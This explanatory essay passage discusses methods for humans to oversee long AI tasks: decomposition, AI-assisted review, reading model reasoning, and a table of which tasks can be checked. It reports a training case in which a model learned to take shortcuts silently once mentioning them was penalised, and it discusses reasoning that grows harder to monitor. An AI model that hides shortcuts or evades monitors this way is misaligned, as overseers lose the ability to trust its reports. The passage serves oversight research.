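Some researchers have tried to divide long work so that people can judge each part without understanding the whole. Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early large test, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarised a book one passage at a time, then summarised groups of those summaries until it had one summary of the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts for individual passages, so they could train the model without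 reading the book.

The researchers had people read 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rate the final summaries from 1 to 7. Roughly 5% of the best models' summaries reached 6, about the level of a summary written by a person, and about 15% reached 5. Many of the summaries were accurate in places but read more like lists of events than accounts of a story.

We would expect this from the arithmetic of connections. In a detective novel, a broken watch in chapter 2 may look unimportant until chapter 30. Somebody who sees only chapter 2 will reasonably prefer a summary that leaves the watch out, and the model then can't recover the watch when it combines the summaries. The final summary will miss the clue that solves the murder, even if every judgement along the way was sensible.

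The models are very old, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well current systems summarise books. The experiment is still useful because it tested the final summaries separately from the summaries of individual passages. Scores for each passage couldn't have shown that the final summaries lacked coherence.

Ought, whose case for supervising process appears earlier, took a different approach to research papers. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues built programs out of many small requests to a language model. One request might pick out the relevant paragraphs and another use them to answer a question. When a program gave a wrong answer, a person used a viewing tool to go through the intermediate results and find the part that had failed, then improved it, for example by giving it more context or splitting it further.

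| Task | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after improving the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judging whether a trial's participants followed the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language research papers | 38% | 69% |

These large gains show that people can use visible steps to find and repair faults. But the researchers compared the programs' answers with known correct ones, and this outcome information showed them where to look. Someone checking a new question would have to find the faulty part without knowing that the answer was wrong. The tasks were also short, since each concerned a paper that a person can read in an hour or two. Even after the improvements, about three answers in ten were wrong.

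### Help from AI for the person checking

The software company's move to automated review is the largest recent trial of AI-assisted checking described here, though nobody designed it as an experiment. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests, more than people did, and the rough measures of quality held steady. The automated reviewers may have been good, but these measures could also have held steady with poor reviewers if the assistants were writing better code by then or the worst faults hadn't yet appeared. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate these tools.

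*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a controlled study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, looked at a smaller problem, checking whether statements in AI-written answers are true. It found that people and AI did better together than either did alone when the AI's confidence determined whose rating to use. If an AI checker could confidently handle 160 of the 200 steps in the earlier example, the person could check the other 40 in two hours, saving eight hours. This is safe only if the AI is rarely both confident and wrong.

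The same study found that an AI assistant made people more accurate, but the effect depended on what it showed them. People relied on the assistant too much when it gave its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at deciding when to trust it if it gave only search results and evidence. An AI reviewer that writes "this looks correct" beside each step of the migration may therefore be less useful than one that writes "the billing program reads this column" and lets the engineer judge whether the step is correct.

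Checking a fact takes minutes and usually doesn't depend on 199 others. It is still unclear whether this kind of help works as well for a task that takes several days. The software company's experience suggests that reviewers under pressure would be tempted to rely on the verdict.

### Reading the system's reasoning

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal problems that the actions don't. At step 7 the assistant might write that nobody seems to use the time zones. The engineer could correct this at once, but from the command alone she would learn only that the time zones were gone.

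However, long tasks produce a lot of text. Alibaba's attempts at building whole software projects came to about 700,000 tokens each. A person would need 35 hours to read one, assuming three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Only part of this text is reasoning, but reading even a tenth of the text would take three and a half hours. For most long tasks, another model would have to read the reasoning and pick out passages for people to look at.

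Written reasoning is good evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to leave things out. Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting only the open mentions would have thought the penalty was working well.

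A penalty for mentioning shortcuts can teach a model to take them silently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, a shortcut earns 0.9, and mentioning the shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. An open shortcut then earns 0.4 and a silent one 0.9, so training favours the silent shortcut. The monitor in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment had a similar effect.

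Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This risk limits which steps a trainer can safely score. A trainer can score commands, edits and finished paragraphs without scoring the reasoning. Scoring the reasoning may improve it, as it did in the mathematics experiments, but it also rewards the model for writing reasoning that looks right to the judge. A developer who does this can no longer be sure that the text shows how the model reached its decision.

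The two uses are hard to separate completely. If the engineer gives step 7 a low score because of something she read in the reasoning, the update makes the command less likely, but it can also make the revealing sentence less likely. A developer could reduce this risk by showing the scorer only the actions and having someone else read the reasoning, as long as nothing that person found was used as a reward. The scorer would then have less information, so her approval would probably be less accurate.

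Even if trainers leave the reasoning alone, it may become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming less informative as models get better at solving hard problems without it. If the assistant showed no reasoning for step 7, it could still have thought about the time zones.

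### Which long tasks people can check

How well each method works depends more on when faults in the work appear and who can recognise them than on how many hours the task takes.

| Long task | Judging the result | Judging the steps | Reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building software that has a thorough final test | Works for whatever the test covers | Most useful for actions that nobody can undo | Can help to explain a failed test |
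| Hundreds of similar changes to office records | Works if a program can inspect all the records | Works if clear rules cover each change | Adds little when the rules are clear |
| A long report in a field the overseer knows | Works, but takes an expert's time | Finds false statements, but not a weak overall argument | Can show where a doubtful claim came from |
| An experiment with a surprising result | Weak unless somebody repeats the experiment | Works for faults in the set-up, such as a token limit | Can reveal an assumption that the report leaves out |
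| Running a company's finances for months | Works late, if the accounts are honest | Misses harm that comes from many reasonable-looking actions | Weak if the model can plan without writing the plan down |

For the first two kinds of task, people can oversee much longer work because a program does most of the checking and they spend their time improving the test. The report and the experiment need experts to check them. An organisation can check a few of these a week, but if its assistants produced hundreds, it would face the same shortage of reviewers as the software company.

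None of the methods covers the last kind well. The result may take years to appear and may have many other causes. No single person understands every step, and the steps affect one another. The assistant may also write the reports that people use to judge it, so a fault in its work can hide the evidence of that fault. Research programmes and long-term policy advice have similar problems. A company can still limit the damage by capping how much money the assistant may move, requiring a person's signature for large payments, and having outside accountants examine the bank's own records.
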